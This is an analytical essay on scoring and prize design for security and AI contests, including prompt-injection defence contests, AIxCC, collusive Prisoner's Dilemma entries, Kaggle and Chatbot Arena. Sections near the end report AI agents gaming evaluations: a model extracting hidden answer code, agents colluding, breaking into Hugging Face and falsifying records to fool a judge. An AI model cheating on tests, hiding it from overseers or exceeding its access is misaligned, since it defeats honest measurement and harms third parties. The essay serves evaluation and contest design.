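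An organiser could instead subtract points for every refusal of a harmless request. If a 1% rise in refusals loses the builder as many points as a 1% fall in successful attacks gains, the builder should leave the stricter filter out. The penalty matters especially for models that help people write software, the subject of Amazon's Nova AI Challenge in 2025, because many ordinary programming requests sound dangerous. It needs a large and varied set of harmless requests, or builders will learn to recognise the ones being scored.

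For each secret, an attacking team earned

score = (1,050 − 50 × conversations used + bonus) × 0.85ⁿ,

where n is the number of teams that extracted it. After an opening period with gentler rules, the first three teams received bonuses of 200, 100 and 50. Only conversations in a scored phase counted, so teams could practise freely beforehand. In the organisers' example, one team succeeds first with three conversations and a second team follows with five. The first earns (1,050 − 150 + 200) × 0.85² ≈ 795 and the second about 650. The factor of 0.85 works as it does in Microsoft's LLMail-Inject.

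Every accepted defence failed at least once, though some may have been stronger than others. Only 4% of the 137,063 recorded conversations extracted a secret, and 30 of the 65 attacking teams never succeeded. The organisers could still pick winners because they ranked the defences by how many teams broke them, whereas a prize reserved for an unbroken defence would have gone to nobody. The models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models would keep a secret.

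Two teams, WreckTheLine and Hestia, finished in the top three both as builders and as attackers. Participants often guessed correctly that other teams' defences would resemble their own. Ruef and colleagues also found that attackers who had entered a working program were more likely to find security flaws than those who had not. Strong teams may be good at both jobs, but an organiser who wants good attackers has some reason to let builders attack too.

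A team that both builds and attacks could attack its own defence. The SaTML organisers gave zero points for this. They also counted only each attacker's best 42 results out of 44, so a team that had built two defences could still reach the maximum score.

### Paying for repairs

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), ended in August 2025 with seven automated systems in the final. The systems had to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source projects, rather than in software written by the entrants. The top three prizes were $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025).

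The scoring guide from AIxCC (2025) gives much more weight to repairing a flaw than to proving that it exists:

| Submission | Points if immediate | Points at the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof, an input that triggers the flaw | 2 | 1 |
| Patch that repairs the flaw | 6 | 3 |
| Correct pairing of the proof with the patch | 4 | 2 |

A team that immediately did all three earned 12 points, only 2 of which were for the proof. Teams lost points for an incorrect pairing. They could also earn up to 1 point for judging whether a bug report was genuine, and more for linking the report to their own findings.

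The organisers then multiplied a team's total for each project by

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. Most failed or redundant patches counted as inaccurate. With 90% accuracy a team lost almost nothing, with 50% it lost 6%, and with 30% it lost 24%.

This only mildly deters guessing. A team with 30 points on a project from eight submissions, six of them accurate, might consider a late patch that would earn 4 points if it works. A wrong patch would lower the team's score by about 0.25 points, so submitting the patch raises its expected score if the patch has more than a 6% chance of working. Even if only six of the team's first 20 submissions had been accurate, a 12% chance would be enough. Most software maintainers would not want to review patches with such poor odds.

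The ranking made inaccuracy far more expensive for one team. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that only 31.7% of the patches from the company Theori were accurate, mostly because of bursts of invalid submissions on a few projects. Theori lost 16.3 points to the multiplier and finished third, 8.7 points behind the security company Trail of Bits, which it would have beaten without the penalty. Second place paid $1.5 million more than third, or about $92,000 for each point of the penalty. Theori could not have known the exact figure in advance because it depended on its rivals' scores.

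Zhang and colleagues, who include organisers and members of several competing teams, also studied how the systems adapted to the rules. All seven submitted proofs as soon as they could, because proofs lost value over time and duplicates did not reduce accuracy. They were more careful with patches. Four systems looked for the smallest set of patches that would stop every known crash, because redundant patches counted as inaccurate. One of these, Shellphish, waited at least an hour before submitting in case it found a better set.

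Three systems also submitted patches for suspected flaws they had not managed to trigger, but delayed these patches to limit the risk. Theori waited at least 45 minutes, Fuzzing Brain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline. By waiting until the halfway point, when a patch was worth 4.5 points instead of 6, Fuzzing Brain gave up a quarter of the patch's value for a chance to find better evidence. That seems sensible if many early guesses would have been wrong.

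The organisers tested each patch against their own proofs of that flaw and those from all the teams. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains that this rule favours patches that remove the cause of a flaw over those that only block one input. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that a team could also use proofs to defeat its rivals' patches and lower their accuracy.

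A team would lose few points by defeating a rival's patch this way. Only a team's last proof of a flaw counted for points, so a team that had sent one immediately would drop from 2 points to 1.5 by sending a different version halfway through. If the new version defeated a rival's patch, the rival could lose as much as 9 points: 6 for the patch and 3 because its pairing with a proof was then worth less. This is close to sabotage, although it also helps the organiser by testing the patch more thoroughly. The finalists do not seem to have pursued it, since all seven tried to filter out duplicate proofs before submitting.

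Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and repaired 25%. The improvement cannot be credited to the scoring rules alone, because the language models, the teams' systems and the challenges also changed.

The final scores are also weak evidence about which approach was best. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to reliability. Team Atlanta's system kept working throughout the 143 hours, while several others largely stopped scoring partway through. Mayhem still won in 2016 despite its failure, but in both finals systems that could not keep running lost points that a different scoring rule would not have restored.

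A large reward for patches is useful only if the judge can recognise a good patch. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to repair the same flaws under laboratory conditions. Human experts found serious mistakes in 20 of the 53 patches that passed the automatic checks. Some stopped the crash but left the underlying flaw, and others changed what the program did. An organiser who relies on automatic checks may therefore pay for many patches that a maintainer would reject.

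### Planted flaws

When entrants build the targets, a builder can deliberately leave a flaw and tell an allied attacker where to find it. The two may be friends, or one person who has entered under two names. If the attacker earns a bounty B for the flaw and the builder loses L, the pair gains

B − L,

and profits whenever the bounty is larger than the loss. With a bounty of £500 and a loss of £200, each planted flaw earns the pair £300, and the organiser learns nothing about security. A fine could deter the pair, but if the judge recognises only one planted flaw in ten, the fine has to exceed £3,000. Proving that a mistake was deliberate is difficult, so the real detection rate might be even lower.

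Raising the builder's loss above the bounty stops the builder and attacker from profiting by planting flaws, but it lets them profit by hiding real ones. Suppose the attacker earns £200 for a genuine flaw and the builder loses £500. The builder can offer the attacker £350 to keep quiet, which leaves each of them £150 better off, although the builder still risks losing the £500 if somebody else finds the flaw. Setting the two amounts equal removes both temptations, because neither planting nor hiding a flaw increases what the pair earns together.

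Ruef and colleagues made them equal in points. They argue that builders and attackers have no incentive to help each other, since one side gains exactly what the other loses. But they awarded separate prizes to the best builders and the best attackers, and a point can be worth more money on one side than on the other. The pair profits if

B × value of a point to the attacker > L × value of a point to the builder.

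If the best builder and the best attacker each receive £1,000, a builder in tenth place has no realistic chance of a prize, so it can lose another 1,000 points without losing any money. If M is 100, planting five security failures gives those points to an allied attacker, which could be enough for the attacker to win. The pair can then share the prize. Equal gains and losses in points prevent this only if the organiser also pays both sides at the same fixed rate per point.

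Rules that reward original attacks can make the problem worse. When attackers share the credit for a bug, an ally who alone knows about a planted flaw gets the full amount, while each finder of an obvious bug gets a fraction. The effect is just as strong under the SaTML formula. A team that is the only one to extract a secret, does so in one conversation and receives the first-place bonus earns 1,200 × 0.85 = 1,020 points. If ten teams extract the secret, a team that needed one conversation and received no bonus earns about 197 points. One well-hidden weakness could therefore be worth as much to an ally as five ordinary successes.

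The contests differ in how closely they tie the attacker's gain to the builder's loss:

| Contest | What the builder loses | What the attacker gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build It, Break It, Fix It | The bug's full value | The same amount, shared among finders |
| Cyber Grand Challenge | Part of the program's score for the round | A higher evaluation factor |
| SaTML 2024 | 15% of the defence's remaining value | Up to 1,020 points |
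| AIxCC | Up to 9 points for a patch that fails and its pairing, plus some accuracy | No points for defeating the patch |

*House Rules* (IEEE Security & Privacy, 2018) lists discouraging collusion among the aims of the Cyber Grand Challenge's scoring. But the scoring formula did not guarantee that one team's gain would equal another's loss. A weak team could let a strong ally attack a program that was already scoring badly. The weak team would lose little, while the ally's gain would be multiplied by its own high availability and security scores.

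In AIxCC the organisers planted the flaws themselves, so entrants had none to plant. The drawback is that such a contest cannot show who can build a system that is secure from the start. Rivals could still agree not to test each other's patches, since testing them earned no points.

### The cost of equal stakes

If builders lose as much for each flaw as attackers gain, a bounty large enough to attract attackers can drive builders away. Suppose an attacker spends £50 to search a program and has a 10% chance of finding a flaw. It needs a bounty of at least £500 to break even, so each flaw found also costs the builder at least £500. A builder that receives £1,000 for a useful program and expects attackers to find three flaws would lose at least £500 on average, so it would do better not to enter or to remove most of the program's features.

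The organiser can raise the payment for a useful program to £2,000. The builder can then expect to keep £500, and the attackers can expect to earn £1,500. The budget is predictable because the organiser pays £2,000 in total however many flaws the attackers find, provided the builder's losses cover all the bounties. But £500 may still be too little for weeks of work, in which case the organiser would have to raise the payment further.

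A builder also cannot lose more than its £2,000 payment, which is gone once attackers have found four flaws at £500 each. If the organiser keeps paying bounties after that, a fifth planted flaw costs the builder nothing and earns its ally £500. The organiser can prevent this by capping the total bounties on each program at the builder's payment, although attackers then have little reason to look for more than four flaws. An organiser who wants a complete list could collect a deposit from builders, but that would keep out people with little money.

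Because of these limits, organisers may want to set the bounty above the loss and rely on judges to detect planted flaws. This could work in a small contest where the organisers know the entrants and can read all the code, but it is much riskier in an open contest where anyone can register several accounts.

### Dividing the prize money

The organiser also has to decide how to divide the money between builders and attackers. With too few attackers, a builder can look secure because nobody examined its program properly. Suppose a contest has ten builders, each attacker examines two programs, and each examination has a 50% chance of finding any particular flaw.

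| Attackers | Examinations per program | Share of flaws found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 75% |
| 20 | 4 | 94% |
| 40 | 8 | 99.6% |

With five attackers, luck largely decides which of two equally flawed programs ranks higher. Doubling that to ten improves the ranking considerably. Going from 20 to 40 adds very little, and the money for the extra attackers would do more good as prizes for builders. The table assumes that attackers spread out evenly across the programs, which they may not. Ruef and colleagues showed each attacking team the programs in a different order so that the teams wouldn't all favour the first names on a list.

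Attacking usually requires less preparation than building, so equal prizes may attract more attackers. The SaTML contest gave awards to the top three teams on each side, and 39 teams submitted defences while 65 attacked. In the first Build It, Break It, Fix It contest of 2015, 61 teams built and 65 attacked, but 58 teams did both. When most teams take both roles, the balance of prizes affects how they divide their time more than which side they join.

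AIxCC combined points for proofs of flaws and points for patches in one score instead of awarding separate prizes. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned 70.1 points for proofs, second only to Team Atlanta's 79.6, but it lost most of its patch points because of a software bug. It finished sixth and won no prize. DARPA wanted repaired software, so it made sense to give patches more weight. An organiser who mainly wants a thorough search for flaws should give proofs more weight or pay a separate prize for them.

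The organiser can use the attackers' results to decide how to split the money between builders and attackers in the next contest. If each additional attacker still finds many new flaws, the ranking of the builders is not yet reliable and more money should go to attackers. If additional attackers mostly report flaws that others have already found, even though the rules reward original ones, the organiser can move some of the attackers' money to the builders.

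## How entrants exploit the rules instead of doing the task

A builder who plants a flaw for an ally to find makes money without making anything more secure. Entrants in other contests can take similar shortcuts by registering many programs that help one another, resubmitting until they get a good score by luck, or interfering with the organiser's scoring. Agents also find shortcuts that their entrants never asked for, and threatening to withhold the prize is much less effective at preventing those.

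### Many entries, one winner

A contest in 2004 marked the twentieth anniversary of the publication of Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments. This time the organisers invited researchers to enter more than one program, and in one version of the contest some moves went wrong at random. The University of Southampton entered 112 programs, in four teams of 28, and took the top three places.

In *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) explain how their programs recognised one another. The programs could communicate only through their moves, so each began every match with a fixed sequence of cooperations and defections that served as a password. One program in each team was the leader. When an ordinary member recognised its leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match and let the leader defect. Ordinary members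 cooperated with one another and defected against programs outside the team.

As in Axelrod's tournaments, a program earned 5 points for defecting against a cooperator and 1 point when both sides defected. In a match of 200 rounds with a seven-move password, the leader could earn 193 × 5 = 965 points from an ordinary member in the 193 rounds after the password, while an outsider could earn at most 193. Each ordinary member could therefore put its leader 772 points ahead of every outsider, and 27 members could put it almost 21,000 points ahead.

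In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, rival entrants Slany and Kienreich give the top scores among the 223 programs in the version without random errors.

| Place | Program | Entrant | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | StarSN | Southampton | 117,057 |
| 2 | StarS | Southampton | 110,611 |
| 3 | StarSL | Southampton | 110,511 |
| 4 | Grim | standard program | 100,611 |
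| 5 | OmegaTitForTat | Slany and Kienreich | 100,604 |

Many of Southampton's other programs finished at the bottom, according to press coverage quoted in the forum post *TFT KO'd by TSG in IPD* (2004). Press reports put the number of Southampton programs at 60, but the team's own figures add up to 112.

The Southampton team also changed the ranking of the other entrants. Grim plays like the Grudger in the earlier example, which works well when half the field defects against outsiders. OmegaTitForTat sometimes tries to restore cooperation, and it lost points each time it did so with a Southampton program. Slany and Kienreich argue that OmegaTitForTat, their own program, was better than Grim. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but their explanation is plausible.

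Random errors make passwords harder to use. If one move in ten goes wrong, two teammates with seven-move passwords both complete them correctly only 23% of the time. A shorter password is more likely to be played correctly, but an outsider is also more likely to play it by accident. Rogers and colleagues solved this with error-correcting codes, which add extra moves so that a program can recognise a password despite a few mistakes.

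| Opening | Outsider not mistaken for a teammate | Teammates recognise each other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 moves, no correction | 75% | 53% |
| 7 moves, no correction | 98% | 23% |
| 7 moves, corrects one error | 88% | 72% |
| 15 moves, corrects three errors | 94% | 89% |

### Was it cheating?

Southampton does not seem to have broken any rule. The organisers had invited multiple entries, and Slany and Kienreich report that the call for participation explicitly allowed programs to cooperate. The university was also open about its approach. Its announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), opens by describing a solution that allows computer agents "to collude, rather than compete".

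But researchers learned little from the result about how to play the repeated game well, which was the point of Axelrod's contest. The winning leader played ordinary Tit for Tat against outsiders. Rogers and colleagues found that several other programs easily beat Tit for Tat in their own test field, so the leader won because of its helpers.

The organisers also applied their rules unevenly. Slany and Kienreich submitted a team with more than 10,000 clones, but the organisers admitted only one of them. Slany and Kienreich calculate that 100 more clones would have put their leader first, 43% ahead of Southampton's. The main problem seems to be that the contest set no clear limit on how many programs an entrant could add.

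### Limiting the number of entries

In 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs, but that limit was far too high to stop teams of programs from winning, and more researchers entered teams than before. The lead programs of different teams took three of the top four places in the version without errors. In simulations by Rogers and colleagues, with 18 outside programs and a 10% error rate, a team of three programs won 86% of tournaments and a team of five won 96%.

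A limit of one program per person works better if the organiser can tell who the entrants are. In 2004 Slany and Kienreich entered two programs, a leader and a helper, under the name of an invented Romanian student. In his e-mail, they asked the organisers to copy the helper as often as possible, and they included deliberate mistakes to make it convincing. The organisers admitted only one copy, but Slany and Kienreich report that nobody noticed the deception. Strict identity checks would probably have exposed it, but they take up the organiser's time and may put off honest entrants who want to remain anonymous.

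The organiser can also look for collusion in the matches, but this can produce false accusations. In the 2005 league for single programs, Slany and Kienreich, who came a close second, noticed that two programs near the bottom kept cooperating with the winner while it defected. They suspected a hidden team, but then found that the same two programs had also cooperated with their own entry, which they insist was not colluding. They concluded that the winner was most likely innocent too.

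Slany and Kienreich also prove that no computer program can decide, for every possible pair of programs, whether they collude in a simple sense. The proof depends on programs that could run forever, so it matters less in a tournament with time limits. There the organiser can run every match and look at the moves, although it is harder to work out whether the moves were planned.

Ranking entrants by the average score of all their programs, as with the allied factories earlier, removes the need to judge their intent. A pair that sacrifices one program for the other then earns 5 + 0 = 5 points a round instead of the 6 it would earn by cooperating. Recognising teammates still helps. In the simulations with random errors, a team of five averaged 2.35 points a round, while the best outsider scored 2.22.

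Removing the worst program and replaying the tournament has a similar weakness. When there are errors, teammates cooperate more reliably than strangers, so ordinary members often score well and survive. Rogers and colleagues found that removing the program with the lowest total over all rounds so far raised a five-program team's success rate from 96% to 100%. Removing the lowest scorer of the latest round instead lowered the rate to 55%, but largely because it made the results more random, which is bad for honest entrants too.

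A reader commenting on Crooked Timber's *Iterated PD* (2004) points out that the Southampton result depended on extra entries being free. With a fee of £50 per program, 27 helpers would cost £1,350, more than a first prize of £1,000. The organiser could make the first entry free so that newcomers pay nothing, but would then need identity checks again.

### Submitting until the score looks good

An entrant with a single account can also exploit luck by submitting repeatedly. This is a familiar problem in Kaggle's machine-learning competitions, where entrants predict hidden labels. Kaggle scores each submission on some of these labels for a public leaderboard and uses the rest for the final ranking.

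*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how an entrant could climb the public leaderboard without learning anything about the task. Suppose the labels are all yes or no. The entrant submits many random lists of answers, keeps those that score better than 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept list beat 50% by luck, and the vote combines these small advantages into a larger one. With 4,000 public labels and 500 random lists, a rough calculation puts the combined list at about 58% on the public labels, but still only 50% on labels outside the public set.

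Entrants can also do this by accident. An entrant who tries 500 small changes to a serious program and keeps those that raise the public score is partly selecting for luck. The hidden labels protect the final prize, but the public leaderboard may meanwhile lead entrants to copy the wrong ideas. Kaggle limits how often people can submit and rounds the scores slightly, which slows the problem but also gives honest entrants less feedback.

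### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when a submission is clearly better than the entrant's previous best. Their method, the Ladder, works with the error rate, so lower is better, and with a step size η chosen in advance:

1. Compute the error rate of the new submission.
2. If it is lower than the published best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
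3. Otherwise, show the old best again.

With a step of 1 percentage point, five submissions might go as follows:

| Submission | Measured error | Published error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30.2% | 30% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 30% |
| 3 | 28.8% | 29% |
| 4 | 28.4% | 29% |
| 5 | 27.9% | 28% |

The entrant learns only that submission 2 was not a clear improvement. Error rates lie between 0 and 100%, so a step of 1 percentage point allows only about 100 improvements, however many times the entrant submits. This limits how much the entrant can learn about the secret labels.

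For k submissions and n public labels, Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows no faster than

(log k ÷ n)^(1/3),

apart from a constant factor. Under the random-list attack, the error of Kaggle's method grows at least as fast as √(k ÷ n). If an entrant makes 10,000 submissions instead of 100, √k becomes ten times as large, while the Ladder's limit rises by only 26%.

Choosing η is awkward, because a large step hides real progress and a small one lets luck through. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a version that sets the step automatically to

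s ÷ √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the old and new submissions' errors, label by label. If 3,600 labels count and exactly one of the two submissions is right on 10% of them, s is about 0.32 and the new one has to be better by about 0.5 percentage points. If they differ on only 1% of labels, 0.17 points is enough. The test is fairly lenient. A submission that is no better than the old one would pass by luck roughly 15% of the time.

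Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rerun a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. It produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had, with a few swaps in the top ten. Little overfitting had happened in that competition, so the test shows only that the Ladder does little harm. The evidence that it stops abuse comes from the proof and from simulated attacks. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Blum and Hardt also found that the leading submission was significantly better than only two of the other nine in the top ten, which is a concern for anyone who pays by rank.

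The Ladder's drawback is that honest entrants do not see small improvements. An entrant who makes ten real gains of 0.1 points may see no change until several have added up. The usual version also assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of secret labels the organiser needs for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team. This works without knowing who owns which account, but it is more conservative.

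### Testing 27 models in private

Chatbot Arena is a popular leaderboard that ranks language models by user votes. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4.

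Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and luck in the votes gives each rating a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will then be about 20 points too high on average, compared with about 8 points if there were only three versions. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so some of the gain from choosing the best would have been real.

Singh and colleagues accept that there are valid reasons for private testing, and a company could reasonably say that trying several versions and releasing the one people like is good product development. They object that only some companies knew they could test privately, and that nobody had to publish the bad results. They also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

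Private tests also give a company more requests and votes to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Chatbot Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models whose parameters anyone can download received 29.7% between them. In an experiment, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from similar requests. Such training may improve answers for Chatbot Arena's users but not for other people.

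Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They began the study after one of their own models appeared less often than its rivals. They asked the organisers about this in November 2024 and learned of the private tests. In December the organisers published a policy in which they promised to show models at consistent rates. Singh and colleagues believe their questions partly prompted the policy, and they report that the rates still differed afterwards.

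Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had quietly been removed from the leaderboard, although the official list of removed models contained only 47. They propose that the organisers add and remove models under the same rules whoever made them, publish every score permanently, and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

Publishing every score would remove the advantage of hiding bad ones. It would also reveal unfinished products to competitors, so some companies might test less or test under other names. An organiser could instead let companies test privately, then discard those votes and rate the released model only on new ones. The rating would then exclude the luck that helped the company choose that version. Collecting the new votes would take time, and the company would still keep what it had learned from the private tests.

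### When cheating counts as a success

Agents can also raise their scores by interfering with the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended enormously on how METR counted such attempts:

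| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The way cheating is counted can change an agent's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if the cheated tasks are left out. The same ten attempts can therefore put the time horizon below or above the length of these tasks.

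Leaving out attempts that involved cheating can bias the result. An agent probably cheats more often on tasks that it cannot solve honestly, so the remaining tasks are easier than the full set. In METR's case, this left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting cheating as failure can bias the result in the other direction, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks if the shortcut had not existed.

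METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is also the sensible rule for a contest because it removes the reward for detected cheating. But METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what the model can do. It also believes that a task's instructions and exact wording affect how often a model cheats. An organiser who wants to compare agents should therefore give them all the same wording, publish how often each one cheated, and repair and rerun the tasks that allowed it. Repairs take work, and agents may find new bugs in the repaired version.

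### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder, following OpenAI's first report, described the break-in as an attempt to steal the solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

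OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the answers that were supposed to prove success, but they expected a model to read the record of their work and disqualify solutions reached by improper means.

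These agents expected a check, and they looked for ways to deceive the judge or falsify the record instead of solving the tasks properly or giving up. The attack on Hugging Face resulted from that search. METR found small falsified parts in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat.

METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the enormous records. They describe these agents as often unreliable, so the counts are approximate. The investigated agents' own discussions still show fairly directly what they were trying to do, and suggest that an announced judge may not be enough to stop entrants from exploiting the rules.

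A larger penalty can make hiding more attractive. The penalty rule from the section on specified behaviours assumes that the agent cannot change its chance of getting caught. Suppose it can hide its cheating and lower that chance from 50% to 10%. Hiding then saves it an average of 40 points if the penalty is 100 points and 400 if the penalty is 1,000, so the larger penalty gives it reason to put ten times as much effort into hiding. The larger penalty may still prevent cheating, but only if the agent does better by working honestly.

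Entrants can score on an impossible task only by cheating. The organiser can check beforehand that every task has a solution, which takes a lot of work when the tasks are difficult, or award some points for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. The second option requires some tasks that the organiser already knows to be solvable or impossible, and the award has to be small. If a correct solution earns 1 point and any unchallenged report of impossibility earns 0.3, an agent with less than a 30% chance of solving a task does better by reporting it as impossible than by trying to solve it.

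The organiser should also keep the scoring program and the official record on a separate system that the agent cannot reach. This makes the contest slower and more expensive to run. Somebody also has to test the separation, because the Hugging Face case shows that designing it is not enough.

### Judges that can be persuaded

An agent can influence a judge that reads its text, even if it cannot tamper with the scoring system. It can describe a poor result in confident language, leave out any improper steps, or, if the judge is a model, include a prompt injection.

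Where possible, the organiser should use a program to check what happened, such as whether a payment arrived or whether software passes tests that the agent has not seen. An agent can't easily talk its way past such a check, but it can easily pass in the wrong way, for example by copying the right answer without the test revealing it. A model judge can catch some of these cases if it works from logs that the agent could not edit and checks the agent's explanation instead of trusting it.

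People can then review the results that matter most. If there are 100 entries and five prizes, the organiser can start at the top of the ranking and continue until five entries pass. Even if half of those reviewed are rejected for cheating, this takes about ten reviews on average. Under a piece rate, every entry earns money, so every entry needs some chance of a review. Prizes for the top few encourage sabotage and gambling, as an earlier section explained, but they reduce the number of careful reviews needed.

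### Who chose the exploit

People at Southampton chose to enter 112 programs and designed the passwords, and Meta chose how many versions to test. People making such choices can read the rules beforehand and weigh the likely gain against the prize they might lose, so a clear ban gives them a direct reason to stop.

The rules of the Arbitrum Foundation's *Agent Arena*, a trading contest with a $50,000 prize for the highest return, are written for people who might exploit the contest. They prohibit market manipulation, insider trading and collusion between teams, and require all trades to be on a public record. The foundation can disqualify anyone at its sole discretion. With only five named teams, it should have little trouble with fake entrants. It could still have trouble with an agent that discovers a manipulative strategy on its own, because the agent may never have seen the rules and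 losing the prize would not deter it.

Disqualification affects such an agent only through its entrant. Suppose an entrant expects to win £1,000, the agent has a 30% chance of cheating, and the organiser catches 80% of cheats. The risk of disqualification then costs the entrant £240 on average, so it is worth the entrant spending up to that amount on tests, clearer instructions or tighter limits on the agent's tools. (This ignores any extra winnings from undetected cheating.) If the organiser excused entrants who didn't know what their agents were doing, entrants would have little reason to find out.

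Holding entrants responsible can be harsh on someone who tested carefully and missed a rare failure. An organiser could cancel the affected match for a first offence and disqualify the entrant for a second. The price agreements in Andon Labs' simulations would need different treatment, because no outside entrant stood to lose a prize. In that case, the organiser can change the instructions, the environment or the score, and the model's developer can change its training.

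If developers penalise only the cheating they catch during training, a model may learn to cheat less or to hide it better, and detected cases fall either way. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, and says it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it. Similarly, a tournament organiser who sees detected cheating fall from one season to the next can't tell from that alone whether the agents have become more honest or the judge is missing more. Planting a few known loopholes and checking whether the judge notices every agent that uses them would help to distinguish the two.

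## The Scaling Trust Arena: a design that combines these rewards

The Scaling Trust Arena is a contest planned by ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, that will reward teams for running organisations successfully and red teams for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA wants AI agents to run the organisations in a physical space in the UK, where they will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services. The Arena is due to open in early 2027, so there are no results yet, but we can infer some of the behaviour it would encourage from ARIA's published plans.

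The Arena is part of a programme of nearly £50 million that also funds open-source tools and fundamental research. The programme is meant to let agents deal securely with other people's agents, including hostile ones. ARIA argues that tools are unlikely to be secure unless tested against live opponents.

### From tasks to businesses

ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) invited bids to build the Arena, with a budget of about £10 million over three years. It divided the Arena's activities into benchmarks and challenges. A benchmark tests one agent on one skill, and anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. A challenge is a live session between several agents, each given a task and a set of security policies, such as a ban on leaking certain data. ARIA assigned the prize money to the challenges. This seems wise, because entrants who run a benchmark themselves could report a false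 score.

ARIA's example challenges included robots mapping a disaster site, laboratories teaching each other a new method, and an "autonomous business", in which an agent deals with suppliers, manufacturers and customers to sell a product at a profit. The later plan centres on businesses.

| | March 2026 request | Later plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting | Digital first, physical elements later | A physical space in the UK |
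| Launch | October 2026 | Early 2027 |
| Work for ordinary entrants | Complete tasks and respect security policies | Run successful organisations |
| Work for red teams | Make another agent break its security policy | Find and demonstrate weaknesses |
| Prizes | £250,000 a quarter and £1 million a season | A "multi-million pound" pool |

ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and the engineering company Amodo Design. BT6 describes itself as a collective of AI hackers in *Frontier AI Red Team*. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs has already given an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run a shop in San Francisco and manage its two human employees.

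ARIA has released an initial specification of the Arena and is collecting feedback on it. The analysis below is based on the March request and the February programme thesis, so the specification may already settle some of the open questions.

### Two scores and one prize

In March, ARIA proposed scoring each agent on utility (its ability to complete the task) and security (its ability to follow its policies), and plotting both scores on the same graph. Cost and the ability to do well across different challenges would be secondary measures. Profit is the natural measure of utility for a business, although ARIA has said so only for the autonomous-business example.

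A graph lets readers see the compromise each agent makes, but it doesn't say who should receive the money. Take four invented agents:

| Agent | Utility | Security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent | 0 | 100 |
| Careful | 70 | 80 |
| Bold | 90 | 60 |
| Imitator | 65 | 75 |

Careful beats the Imitator on both measures, and the Imitator is the only agent that any other agent beats on both. A prize for every agent not beaten in this way would therefore reward Silent for never talking to anyone. ARIA uses an agent like Silent as an example of one that is secure but useless.

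An organiser could instead draw a rectangle from the corner of the graph to each agent's point and award points for the area that no other agent's rectangle covers. Silent then earns nothing because its rectangle has no width. Bold earns 20 × 60 = 1,200 points, and Careful earns 425. Careful would have earned 1,400 if the Imitator had not entered. Whoever entered Bold could therefore enter the Imitator under another name to damage Careful, even though the Imitator earns nothing. Adding or multiplying the two scores would prevent this trick, but the organiser would have to decide how much security is worth.

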